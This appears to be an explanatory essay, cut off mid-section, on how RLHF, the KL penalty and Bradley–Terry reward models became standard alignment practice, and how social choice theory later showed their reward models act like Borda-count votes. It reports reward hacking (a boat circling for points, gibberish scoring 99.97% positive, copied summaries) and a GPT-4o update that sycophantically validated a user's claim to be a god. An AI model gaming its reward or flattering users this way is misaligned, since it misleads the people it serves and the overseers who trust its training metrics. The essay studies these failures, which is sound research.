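# Alignment techniques that became standard before theory justified them

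## What does it mean for a safety technique to come before its theory?

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to behave as its developers and users intend. Much of it relies on techniques that engineers adopted because they worked in experiments. The theory came later, usually from other people, and did not always support the engineers' assumptions.

Four of these techniques have a record long enough to judge. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between a model's outputs, and developers train the model to produce more of the kind people chose. The KL penalty, which usually accompanies RLHF, lowers the model's score when its behaviour drifts away from what it was before that training. Engineers use dropout and ensembles to estimate a neural network's uncertainty from how much answers disagree, either across many runs of one network with random parts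 switched off (dropout) or across several separately trained networks (ensembles). Red-teaming is a structured search, by people or software, for inputs that make a system behave badly.

Each technique came with an assumption that looked reasonable at the time. Practitioners assumed that one score fitted to many people's choices captures what those people prefer, and that keeping the trained model close to a known model stops it from exploiting errors in the score. They also assumed that disagreement between networks indicates missing knowledge, and that when an intensive search finds little, there is little to find.

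### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Training starts with pretraining, in which, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers expose the network to billions or trillions of examples and adjust the strengths of its internal connections when it makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model continues text and does little else. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives a sample from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

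The steps that turn such a model into an assistant took their classic form in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The OpenAI team started with the base model GPT-3 and hired 40 contractors to label data. The contractors first wrote good responses to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. These demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts.

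Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. The team used these rankings to train a separate network, the reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends on the difference between the two responses' scores.

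The last step was reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The language model wrote a response, the reward model scored it, and an optimization algorithm changed the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. The reward model's scores replaced the contractors' judgments, so its errors in predicting those judgments became part of the training signal.

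Reinforcement learning trains a policy, which is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. Lambert gives the example of a thermostat, where the situation is the room's temperature and the actions are switching the heater on or off. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the whole response, so the policy is a probability distribution over responses. The reference policy is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, usually the fine-tuned model.

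Training recipes have grown since 2022. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, uses about a million fine-tuning examples and about a million preference pairs, by Lambert's count. It also has a stage that Ouyang and colleagues did not use, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this stage, a program replaces the reward model and checks the answers to mathematics or coding problems.

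### KL divergence

To penalise drift, developers need a number for it. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write P(y) for the probability that the policy gives response y, and Q(y) for the probability that the reference policy gives it. Then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) × ln( P(y) / Q(y) ),

with the sum running over all possible responses. Because the formula uses natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

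Suppose the reference policy answers some question in one of two ways, confidently or with hedges, each half the time. After training, the policy answers confidently with probability 0.9 and hedges with probability 0.1. The divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

The KL divergence would be zero if nothing had changed. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.511 instead of 0.368, so KL divergence is not strictly a distance, although engineers often call it one.

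RLHF puts the policy first in the formula, so the divergence is large when the policy favours responses that the reference policy almost never gave. But it grows slowly as those responses get rarer. If the policy always gives a response that the reference gave once in a thousand times, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. If the reference gave it once in a million times, the divergence only doubles, to about 13.8 nats.

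A language model has too many possible responses to sum over, so trainers sample responses from the policy and average the logarithm of P(y)/Q(y). In the two-answer example, each confident sample contributes 0.588 and each hedged one contributes −1.609. If nine in ten samples are confident, the average is again 0.368.

With the penalty included, reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximises

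average reward − β × KL(P‖Q).

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point, a small β lets it move further away to increase reward, and β = 0 removes the penalty.

### Proxy reward, true reward and reward hacking

Training optimizes a score called the proxy reward. The true reward is the quality people wanted that score to measure, and training has no direct access to it. As *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) notes, developers either write a proxy by hand or learn one from human feedback, which may be noisy, inconsistent or dependent on context. In RLHF, the proxy is the reward model's score. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than "human values" in any broader sense. Even a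 reward model that perfectly predicted the preferences of 40 contractors would therefore still be a proxy for what millions of users want.

Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward rises but the true reward stays flat or falls. Many researchers call this overoptimization. In a well-known case, a boat in a racing game earned points by circling to collect power-ups instead of following the track. Reward hacking differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. Lambert points out that a model that hacks its reward does get better at the proxy, even on new prompts, but the proxy is a flawed measure of the true reward.

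*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives one exact definition of reward hacking. A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. If the robot earns a point only for the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on both rewards, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. If the robot earns a point for the attic and another for the bedroom, the pair is not hackable, even though the kitchen still goes unrewarded.

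*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking relative to a starting policy, such as typical human driving. A policy optimized for the proxy is hacking if it earns less true reward than the starting policy. By this standard, the attic-only robot is hacking if it used to clean the bedroom and kitchen, but not if it used to clean nothing. Proving that a pair is hackable shows that some change in policy would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward, while comparing a trained policy with its starting policy can show that training made such a change.

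Skalse and colleagues describe a pattern from earlier experiments in which the proxy reward and the true reward rise together during training, then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising. In one test of nine settings with deliberately imperfect proxies, five produced reward hacking. Reward hacking has also reached the public. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that validated almost anything users told it, including one user's claim to be a god. OpenAI withdrew the update three days later. According to Lambert's *Lecture 9*, the training run had looked healthy on the company's metrics.

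Measuring the true reward in an experiment means asking people, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of people and trained proxy reward models on its labels. This made careful measurement affordable, but they measured the gap between two models, and the gap between a model and people may follow a different pattern.

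### Standard practice

A technique is standard practice if most leading developers use it or report using it, or if laws or official guidance call for it. Developers' reports have to count because direct evidence is scarce. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the public and policymakers know little about how developers build most of the advanced models.

Company disclosures are uneven. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 mentions crowd workers who do "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". This is good evidence that Anthropic still collects human comparisons and red-teams its models, but weak evidence about how it uses the comparisons in training. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports new rounds of automated red-teaming, as well as tests on requests drawn from human red-teamers.

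Whether a technique is standard depends on the date and the kind of training, as the KL penalty shows. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used one in 2026. But he also reports in *Lecture 10* that training with verifiable rewards often drops the penalty, that the developers of the Chinese model GLM-5 removed it to speed up learning, and that recent Kimi models, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. So the penalty is standard where a learned reward model supplies the score, but is disappearing from the training of agents that use tools. Ensembles of reward models are less clearly standard than RLHF or red-teaming, because Lambert lists them among several remedies for overoptimization, not as a fixed part of the recipe.

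### What counts as a theory

People use the word "theory" for very different kinds of results. Some theory describes what a method computes, and the KL penalty has an exact description of this kind. The policy that maximises the penalised objective is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the two-answer example, the confident answer needs a reward advantage of about 2.2 × β to move the policy from 50–50 to 90–10. The formula is correct for any reward, including a mistaken one, so a developer cannot use it to judge whether the resulting policy will be any good.

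A guarantee does address that, under stated assumptions. For the cleaning robot, Skalse and colleagues show that leaving rooms out of the reward is safe as long as the omitted rooms together do not matter more than any single room that the reward includes, which a designer can check. They also prove that for any finite set of policies there is a proxy that cannot be hacked and is neither trivial nor a copy of the true reward's ranking. This result is encouraging but not very practical, because the existence of a safe proxy is no evidence that a given reward model is safe.

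Counterexamples and impossibility results show where guarantees stop. The same paper proves that when every policy is allowed, including those that choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. This is because a policy's expected reward is a sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the rewards. If a policy can shift those frequencies freely and the two sets of weights point in different directions, some shift always raises one total and lowers the other.

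The claim that these techniques came before any theory is only partly true, because a method can be described mathematically for decades and still lack a guarantee that it works. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced KL divergence in 1951, and the Bradley–Terry model dates from 1952. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart described what is now called Goodhart's law, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Researchers were applying KL penalties to dialogue systems by 2017, two years before RLHF was first used on language models. None of this earlier work settled whether a KL penalty would keep a language model from exploiting a reward model's errors, and theory covering that use came later.

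### Confirmed, corrected or overturned

The first step in judging an assumption is to write it down as a claim that could be false, along with how practitioners used it. The assumption is confirmed if it holds as stated in that use, and if someone has proved it or run an experiment that could have refuted it. Years of use without visible trouble are not enough, since the GPT-4o update also looked fine to people watching the metrics.

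An assumption is corrected if it holds only under conditions that nobody had named when the technique spread. We should now be able to state those conditions and give examples where the assumption holds and where it fails. For example, the assumption that leaving a room out of a robot's reward does no harm holds when the reward omits only the kitchen, but fails when it omits both the kitchen and the bedroom.

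The assumption is overturned if it fails in the use it was made for, even if it succeeds elsewhere. Someone who had relied on it to reward the attic alone would have to count it as overturned for that purpose.

When theory refutes the assumption behind a technique, the technique may still be the best one available, for reasons nobody had in mind at the start. The lack of a guarantee doesn't refute the technique either, and even an impossibility theorem does so only with a further step. Skalse and colleagues ask whether any move between allowed policies would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. They call their definitions conservative because they don't ask whether training would find such a move. RLHF starts from one particular policy and usually stays fairly near it, so somebody still has to check whether it could reach the harmful policies.

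## How did training on human comparisons with a KL penalty become standard?

Between 2017 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind combined two older mathematical methods in RLHF. One was a formula from statistics for turning choices between pairs into scores, and the other was a method from control theory for penalizing a system when it departs from its usual behaviour. The researchers explained their reasons at the time in their papers.

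### Scores from choices, and a price on drift

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave their names to the formula for scores in 1952. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), they had independently rediscovered what the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published in 1928. Each item A has a score r(A), and

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

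If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scored option a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the predictions. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other.

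Some versions multiply the difference in utility by a steepness k, which measures how sharply choices respond to that difference. A person with a very high k almost always picks the slightly better item, and a person with k near zero picks almost at random. Choices alone can't separate k from the scale of the utilities, because doubling k and halving every utility leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Researchers usually set k to 1 in reward models, so the scale of the scores also reflects how sharply choices respond.

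In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the Bradley–Terry formula from the axiom that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever other options are available. If the axiom holds, each option has a fixed positive weight, and people choose it with a probability proportional to that weight. Writing the weight as exp(r) gives the formula. But the axiom describes a single set of choice probabilities, so applying the formula to the pooled choices of many people who may want different things requires a further assumption.

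The KL penalty has a different origin. Todorov's 2006 paper *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* considered a system that moves at random between states, and a controller that can change the probabilities of those moves. The controller incurs a penalty equal to the KL divergence between the changed and unchanged probabilities. Todorov chose this penalty partly because KL is a natural measure of the difference between distributions, but mainly because it made the problem tractable. With it, the best control has an exact formula, and a hard nonlinear equation becomes linear. The costs of the states were given, so the KL term was not there to guard against a mistaken cost function.

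In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) used KL control to preserve what a sequence-generating neural network had learned from data, which earlier uses of reinforcement learning had overwritten, and to keep its output varied. They trained a network on existing melodies, then used reinforcement learning to make it follow rules of music theory, with a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the original. They also noted that hand-written rewards often "cannot be fully trusted". People rated the resulting melodies as significantly more pleasing than the original network's, and a second experiment produced a higher share of valid molecules. In both experiments, the reward was a set of rules that a person could read, so its gaps were much easier to find than those in a learned reward model.

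### Comparing video clips

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train behaviour that people can recognise but can't easily demonstrate or write down as a reward, such as a simulated robot's backflip. A contractor read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and either chose the better clip, called the pair a tie or declined to compare them. Each answer took three to five seconds.

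A reward model assigned a reward to each moment of two clips, and the Bradley–Terry formula converted the difference between their totals into a prediction of which clip the contractor would choose. As the policy trained on these rewards, the contractor compared clips of its new behaviour, and those choices updated the reward model.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Results on the seven Atari games were worse, even with 5,500 comparisons. The policy trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, however, human labels beat ordinary reinforcement learning with the same kind of algorithm. Contractors rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, and a policy rarely passes cars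 through random exploration. The robot learned its backflip from 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

Human comparisons were appealing partly because they were inexpensive. The team estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing in an Atari run. They preferred comparisons to numerical ratings because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing. Fitting comparisons also worked much better than fitting scores in the robotics tasks, but neither was consistently better on Atari.

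Christiano and colleagues adjusted the Bradley–Terry formula because it underestimates human error. If two clips differ by 10 points, the formula predicts that a person will pick the worse one about once in 22,000 times, but real people press the wrong button more often than that, however obvious the answer. The team therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which makes the chance of a wrong choice at least 5%. With this assumption, a wrong answer on that pair adds only 3 to the loss that training minimises, instead of 10. The 10% figure was a guess, and the team did not vary it in its published tests.

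Those tests showed that the timing of the comparisons mattered. When the team collected them all at the beginning, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the policy exploited the gaps. In Pong it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the same volley went on forever. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to keep giving feedback as the policy changes. Their policies had started from random weights, so there was no sensible model to keep them near.

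NIPS published the referees' reports on *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). One referee wrote that the paper had "little theory and no guarantees" but recommended it because the problem was important and the results were promising. The same referee asked how closely the learned reward matched the true one, and suspected that people judge a clip by something closer to value, meaning how well things are likely to go from there. For example, a robot that ends a clip well balanced may look better than one that has covered more ground but is about to fall, even if the second has earned more reward so far.

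Another referee wanted a better explanation of why training on 1,400 synthetic comparisons, generated from the true reward, sometimes produced a better policy than training on the true reward itself. The paper had suggested that the learned reward was "better shaped", meaning that it gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward later. None of the three referees asked about the 10% figure or about what the reward model learns when raters disagree.

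### The penalty reaches language models

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. Labelers picked the best of four outputs. After training on 5,000 of these choices to continue stories in a positive or vividly descriptive style, evaluators preferred the new model's writing to the original's 88% of the time for positive style and 86% for descriptive style. Training on 20,000 choices did no better.

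Picking from four options relies on Luce's axiom more heavily than picking from two. Suppose a person is equally likely to choose a cheerful continuation or a gloomy one. If we add a second cheerful continuation that differs by one comma, the axiom requires the chance of choosing the gloomy one to fall from a half to a third, even though the person likes it as much as before. Ziegler and colleagues drew all four options from the same model and noted that pairs of similar outputs played a large role in training.

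"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" followed Jaques and colleagues in adding a KL penalty, for three reasons. The penalty keeps the policy's output varied and stops the policy from moving far outside the range where the reward model is valid. In the style tasks it was also part of the task itself, since labelers judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. The penalty's strength, β, was hard to set directly because runs with the same β could end up at quite different KL divergences. For the style tasks, the team adjusted β during training to reach a target divergence of 10 nats for positive style and 6 for descriptive style.

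To see what happened without the penalty, the researchers trained a policy against a classifier that rated how positive a text was. The policy produced gibberish that began "These These These sound flowed instantly easily" whatever the story was about, and the classifier rated it 99.97% positive on average. Rewarding variety directly, instead of penalizing distance from the reference policy, produced different gibberish with the same score. So the first purpose, encouraging variety, can't explain why the penalty worked. The third, keeping the text readable, follows almost by definition, since text close to a language model's usual output will usually be readable. The second purpose is the one that matters for safety, and the experiment supports it only for errors large enough for anyone to notice.

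An accident in the same project showed that fluent text can still be bad. A bug reversed the sign of the reward, so training favored text that the reward model scored low, while still keeping the policy's output close to natural language. Labelers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy soon produced only sexually explicit text, even from innocent prompts. The researchers were asleep while this happened and found out only after training had finished.

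Summarising was harder. Policies trained on 60,000 human choices copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones by 96% to 4% on Reddit and 84% to 16% on news. They also slightly preferred a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the text. The instructions penalised inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. Labelers could also work fast by looking mainly for copied text, which is quick to check.

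Ziegler and colleagues called this a mismatch between the quality they wanted and what labelers evaluated. The KL penalty was applied throughout training but didn't prevent the copying, because GPT-2 already copied some of the time and training only had to make it do so more often. The reward model had learned what labelers chose, so the problem was mainly that they were choosing the wrong thing.

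### Supervising the labelers

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) changed how they managed labelers. They collected comparisons in large batches, which made quality control easier. They also wrote detailed instructions, answered labelers' questions in a chat room and gave regular feedback. Labelers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other (73%). In the earlier project, labelers had agreed on the best of four Reddit summaries only 46% of the time, though agreement is naturally lower with four options than with two. High agreement after this much coaching is good evidence that labelers had learned the researchers' standard, but not that people in general share it.

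With a dataset of 64,832 comparisons, a 1.3-billion-parameter policy produced summaries that labelers preferred to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the improvement came from the policies learning to write longer summaries. After a correction for length, labelers still preferred the larger 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time. The reward model was also biased toward longer summaries. When a person improved a summary by shortening it, human evaluators preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

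Stiennon and colleagues said the KL penalty keeps the policy varied and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model saw in training. To test the second reason, they trained policies against an earlier version of their reward model, using a range of β values, and asked labelers to judge the results. A little optimization improved the summaries. With more, quality fell below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with labelers' preferences. This is better evidence than the gibberish because people were judging summaries and the decline was gradual. It gave developers a reason to stay near the reference policy but no way to work out in advance how near, so they still had to try several β values and have people judge the results.

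In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT, which extended the method from summaries to almost any request. Labelers preferred the outputs of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT invented facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

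The safety results were less impressive. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but the advantage disappeared without that instruction. When prompted to produce toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. During training, the labelers had mostly rewarded doing what the user asked, and the researchers had told them to put helpfulness first.

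The InstructGPT paper gave only one reason for the KL penalty, which was to reduce overoptimization of the reward model. Jaques and colleagues had earlier wanted the penalty to preserve what a network already knew, but it did this poorly in the InstructGPT experiments. RLHF made GPT-3 worse at several standard tests of reading and translation. Increasing the penalty's weight, β, greatly reduced reward and never fully restored performance on the two reading tests the team used. Mixing some of the original pretraining text into the updates worked better.

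Other developers had a clear reason to copy the recipe, and they could do so without first settling the theory. The reinforcement learning for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. It improved labelers' ratings more than making the model a hundred times larger did.

### Preference learning in 2026

*An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) describes the InstructGPT recipe as the standard approach "for a few years". In 2024 many developers of open models replaced its last two steps with direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. It still uses the Bradley–Terry formula, a reference policy and β. From 2025 the emphasis moved to rewards for answers that a computer can check, and in 2026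 to training agents that use tools over many steps.

Preference learning is still used where no such check exists, as for the style and helpfulness of ordinary conversation. Lambert, who has worked on open models including Tülu and Olmo, says that human preferences "haven't gone away" but that methods for using them now change slowly and get less attention. Much of the feedback also comes from other AI models. His account is a developer's overview and is more reliable for open models than for closed ones, though Anthropic's crowd workers also still compare outputs. The older assumptions still matter because a test suite can't show whether an answer is tactful or a refusal is reasonable, and an AI judge trained on human choices may inherit the problems in those choices.

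### What practitioners assumed

The recipe depended on four assumptions. Several of the researchers who relied on them also recorded doubts.

1. One reward function fits everyone. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the group left out 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the groups they had trained on. That is a small loss, but all five groups had passed the same screening test and followed the same instructions. The researchers themselves wrote that no system can suit everyone's preferences at once, and that the average preference may be the wrong target when a text mainly affects a minority.

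2. Labelers' errors are logistic noise, so people share a view of which response is better and depart from it at random, less often as the gap in quality grows. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If all the comparisons were equally hard, we would see that figure if each labeler picked the better response 84% of the time and slipped on the rest. We would also see it if 84% of labelers always preferred one kind of response and 16% always preferred the other. Most comparisons had a label from only one person, so the training data could hardly distinguish the two cases. The loss functions in the three language-model papers also left out the 10% of random answers that Christiano and colleagues had thought necessary.

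3. Labelers see what matters. The copied summaries had already shown that they might not, and better instructions solved only part of the problem. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT hedged too much partly because they had told labelers to reward humility. They also stopped asking labelers whether an output was potentially harmful, because answering required too much guesswork about how someone would use it.

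4. Staying near the reference policy keeps the reward model valid. The summarisation experiments supported this as a rough tendency, since the reward model's scores became misleading as optimization went further. But practitioners needed more than a tendency. They needed a small KL divergence to rule out serious errors, and no one had shown that it does. A policy can stay close to the reference on average and still give a few responses that the reward model scores far too highly.

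## Does one reward model recover what many people prefer?

If everyone's choices reflect the same reward, fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model to them is well justified, because more comparisons bring the fitted scores closer to that reward. When people disagree, the model still gives each response a single score, combining their choices by a voting rule that the developers of RLHF did not deliberately choose.

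Researchers worked this out late, two years after InstructGPT. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) describes a surge of papers in early 2024 that connected RLHF with social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. In Interconnects' *Reinventing LLM alignment*, an RLHF researcher admits, "I had no idea there were entire subfields of economics" working on such problems, and mentions an invitation to a workshop on the subject in December 2023.

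### When one reward explains every choice

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023), Zhu, Jordan and Jiao assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of a prompt and response, such as those a pretrained language model computes. With n comparisons, the error in the fitted weights is at most of order √(d/n), so quadrupling the number of comparisons halves this bound. The InstructGPT team had split each labeler's ranking of several responses into pairs. Zhu and colleagues proved that this method also converges, although fitting the whole ranking at once makes better use of the data.

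The bound covers only the kinds of difference that the comparisons contain. If labelers rarely saw two responses that differed in humour, the weight on humour could be badly wrong. For any number of comparisons, Zhu and colleagues could construct a case where always choosing the response with the highest fitted reward earns at least 0.1 less than the best policy, on average. This happens because a lucky label can give the highest fitted reward to a response that appears in few comparisons. If developers lower the scores of such responses, the shortfall shrinks at the √(d/n) rate. So even when everyone shares one reward, an accurate fit on the training comparisons doesn't guarantee a good policy.

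More recently, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) proved a result of similar form in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*. They show that a policy trained with a KL penalty falls short of the best one by an amount of order 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts. This supports the hope that a policy will do as well on new prompts as on its training prompts. But the proof assumes the true reward of every response is known, so it has no bearing on whether people's choices reveal that reward.

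Real preference data are also very sparse. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two language models, about 1.7 million votes compared 130 models, so each model appeared in more than 26,000 comparisons. In RLHF, a response usually appears in only one. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that N responses then yield only N/2 comparisons, while estimating a separate score for each response takes at least on the order of N log N. A reward model avoids this problem by predicting scores from features, so a comparison involving one response also informs the scores of similar ones. The paper proves that a neural network fitted this way converges on the true choice probabilities, provided the true reward varies smoothly with the features and training gets close to the best possible fit.

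They also showed that a reward model does not need the exact Bradley–Terry formula to pick the best of several responses. It only has to rank them correctly, a property they call order consistency. An ordinary classifier that predicts whether a response will win its comparison can also have this property, and such classifiers worked as an alternative in more than 12,000 training runs. However, correct ranking is not enough for RLHF with a KL penalty, because the gaps between scores determine how often the penalised policy gives each response.

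Sun and colleagues also point out that the Bradley–Terry formula assumes each response has a fixed true value, which each labeler perceives with a personal bias added. It assumes that the difference between a labeler's biases towards two responses follows the same logistic distribution for every pair. Replacing the logistic distribution with a normal one gives a very similar model, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. The assumption that the distribution is the same for every pair matters more than its shape, because it rules out a topic on which people agree about most responses but split sharply over a few.

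### The fit is a vote count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what scores a reward model learns when people's choices depend on information missing from its input. They call this information hidden context, and it might be the labeler's identity, instructions or mood. They proved that the learned scores rank responses by a voting rule called Borda count. A response's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the other responses.

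The proof is short if every pair comes up equally often and there is no limit on the data. Let p(a,b) be the share of people who prefer a to b, and let r(a) be the fitted score. Fitting changes the scores until, for every response a,

Σ 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))) = Σ p(a,b),

where both sums run over all the other responses b. The left side is the number of contests the model expects a to win, and the right side is the number it really wins. Raising a response's score raises every term on the left, so a response that wins more must end up with a higher score.

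*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins all five votes against green and two against blue, for a Borda score of 7. Blue scores 6 and green scores 2. Solving the equations above with green's reward set to 0 gives fitted rewards of about 1.55 for red and 1.24 for blue.

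| Pair | People who prefer the first colour | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Red and blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red and green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue and green | 60% | 78% |

All three predictions are wrong, and the first is on the wrong side of 50%. Red's percentages still add up to 140 in both columns, as the equation requires. More data would not help, since the table already assumes an unlimited amount. A policy trained on these rewards with little or no KL penalty would nearly always answer red, although three of the five people prefer blue.

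Red may be a reasonable choice. Nobody ranks it last, while two people rank blue last, and a host choosing one colour for the whole group might well choose red. But red's win is harder to defend because it depends on which other colours are included. If we remove green, which nobody ranks first, blue beats red by three votes to two. If we instead add a second blue that everyone likes slightly less than the original, the original blue wins with 11 points to red's 9. A language model often produces several near-copies of the same answer, so the winner can depend on which responses happened to be compared.

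Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. If the three people who like blue best pretend to prefer green to red, red's score falls to 4, green's rises to 5, and blue wins with 6. Paid labelers working from instructions may have little reason to misreport, but users who know that their feedback trains a public chatbot may have more.

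### Strong and weak preferences

The majority's preference can also be the wrong standard, because some people may care about a choice much more than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of its users are well off and lose one unit of utility by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain twenty units. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 3.2 units, but 80% of users prefer an answer without it, so a reward model fitted to users' choices gives a lower score to the answer that mentions it.

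Borda count has the same weakness in general because it uses only each response's position in a person's own ranking, in effect averaging percentiles. Someone for whom a response would be disastrous can rank it last but can't show how much worse it is than the others. Developers may sometimes want this, because it also limits how far a small group with extreme views can move the result.

The same paper proves that the fitted order does match the order of average utilities if people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each one. That distribution can be normal, uniform or many other shapes. The Pell Grant breaks this condition because opinions about it vary far more than opinions about the wording of a greeting. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons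 alone, even with unlimited data. A comparison shows which response a person prefers but doesn't directly measure how much they prefer it.

One test of how much this matters in real data used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. Half of its labels record which response was more helpful, and half record which was less harmful. The test compared reward models trained on each half and on both together, using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 52.4% of the time. The model trained only on harmlessness did so 3.7% of the time, but it did no better than chance at judging which of two ordinary responses was more helpful. The combined model preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time.

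Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained reward models that give each response a range of possible scores. In one version, the response itself accounted for 89% of the variation in utility on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. This drop makes the hidden context detectable even when nobody has recorded it. Judging each response by the low end of its range cut the jailbreak rate to 13.4% in the best case, with accuracy on helpfulness falling from 68.2% to 66.2%. The researchers used real labels, but the conflict came from two sets of instructions, and they tested reward models rather than chatbots trained on them.

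### How bad can the average outcome be?

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measured the possible loss with a number called distortion. They assumed that every person has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and makes Bradley–Terry choices from those utilities with the same steepness k. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy that the method produces. A distortion of 5 means that, for some population, the method delivers a fifth of the highest achievable average utility.

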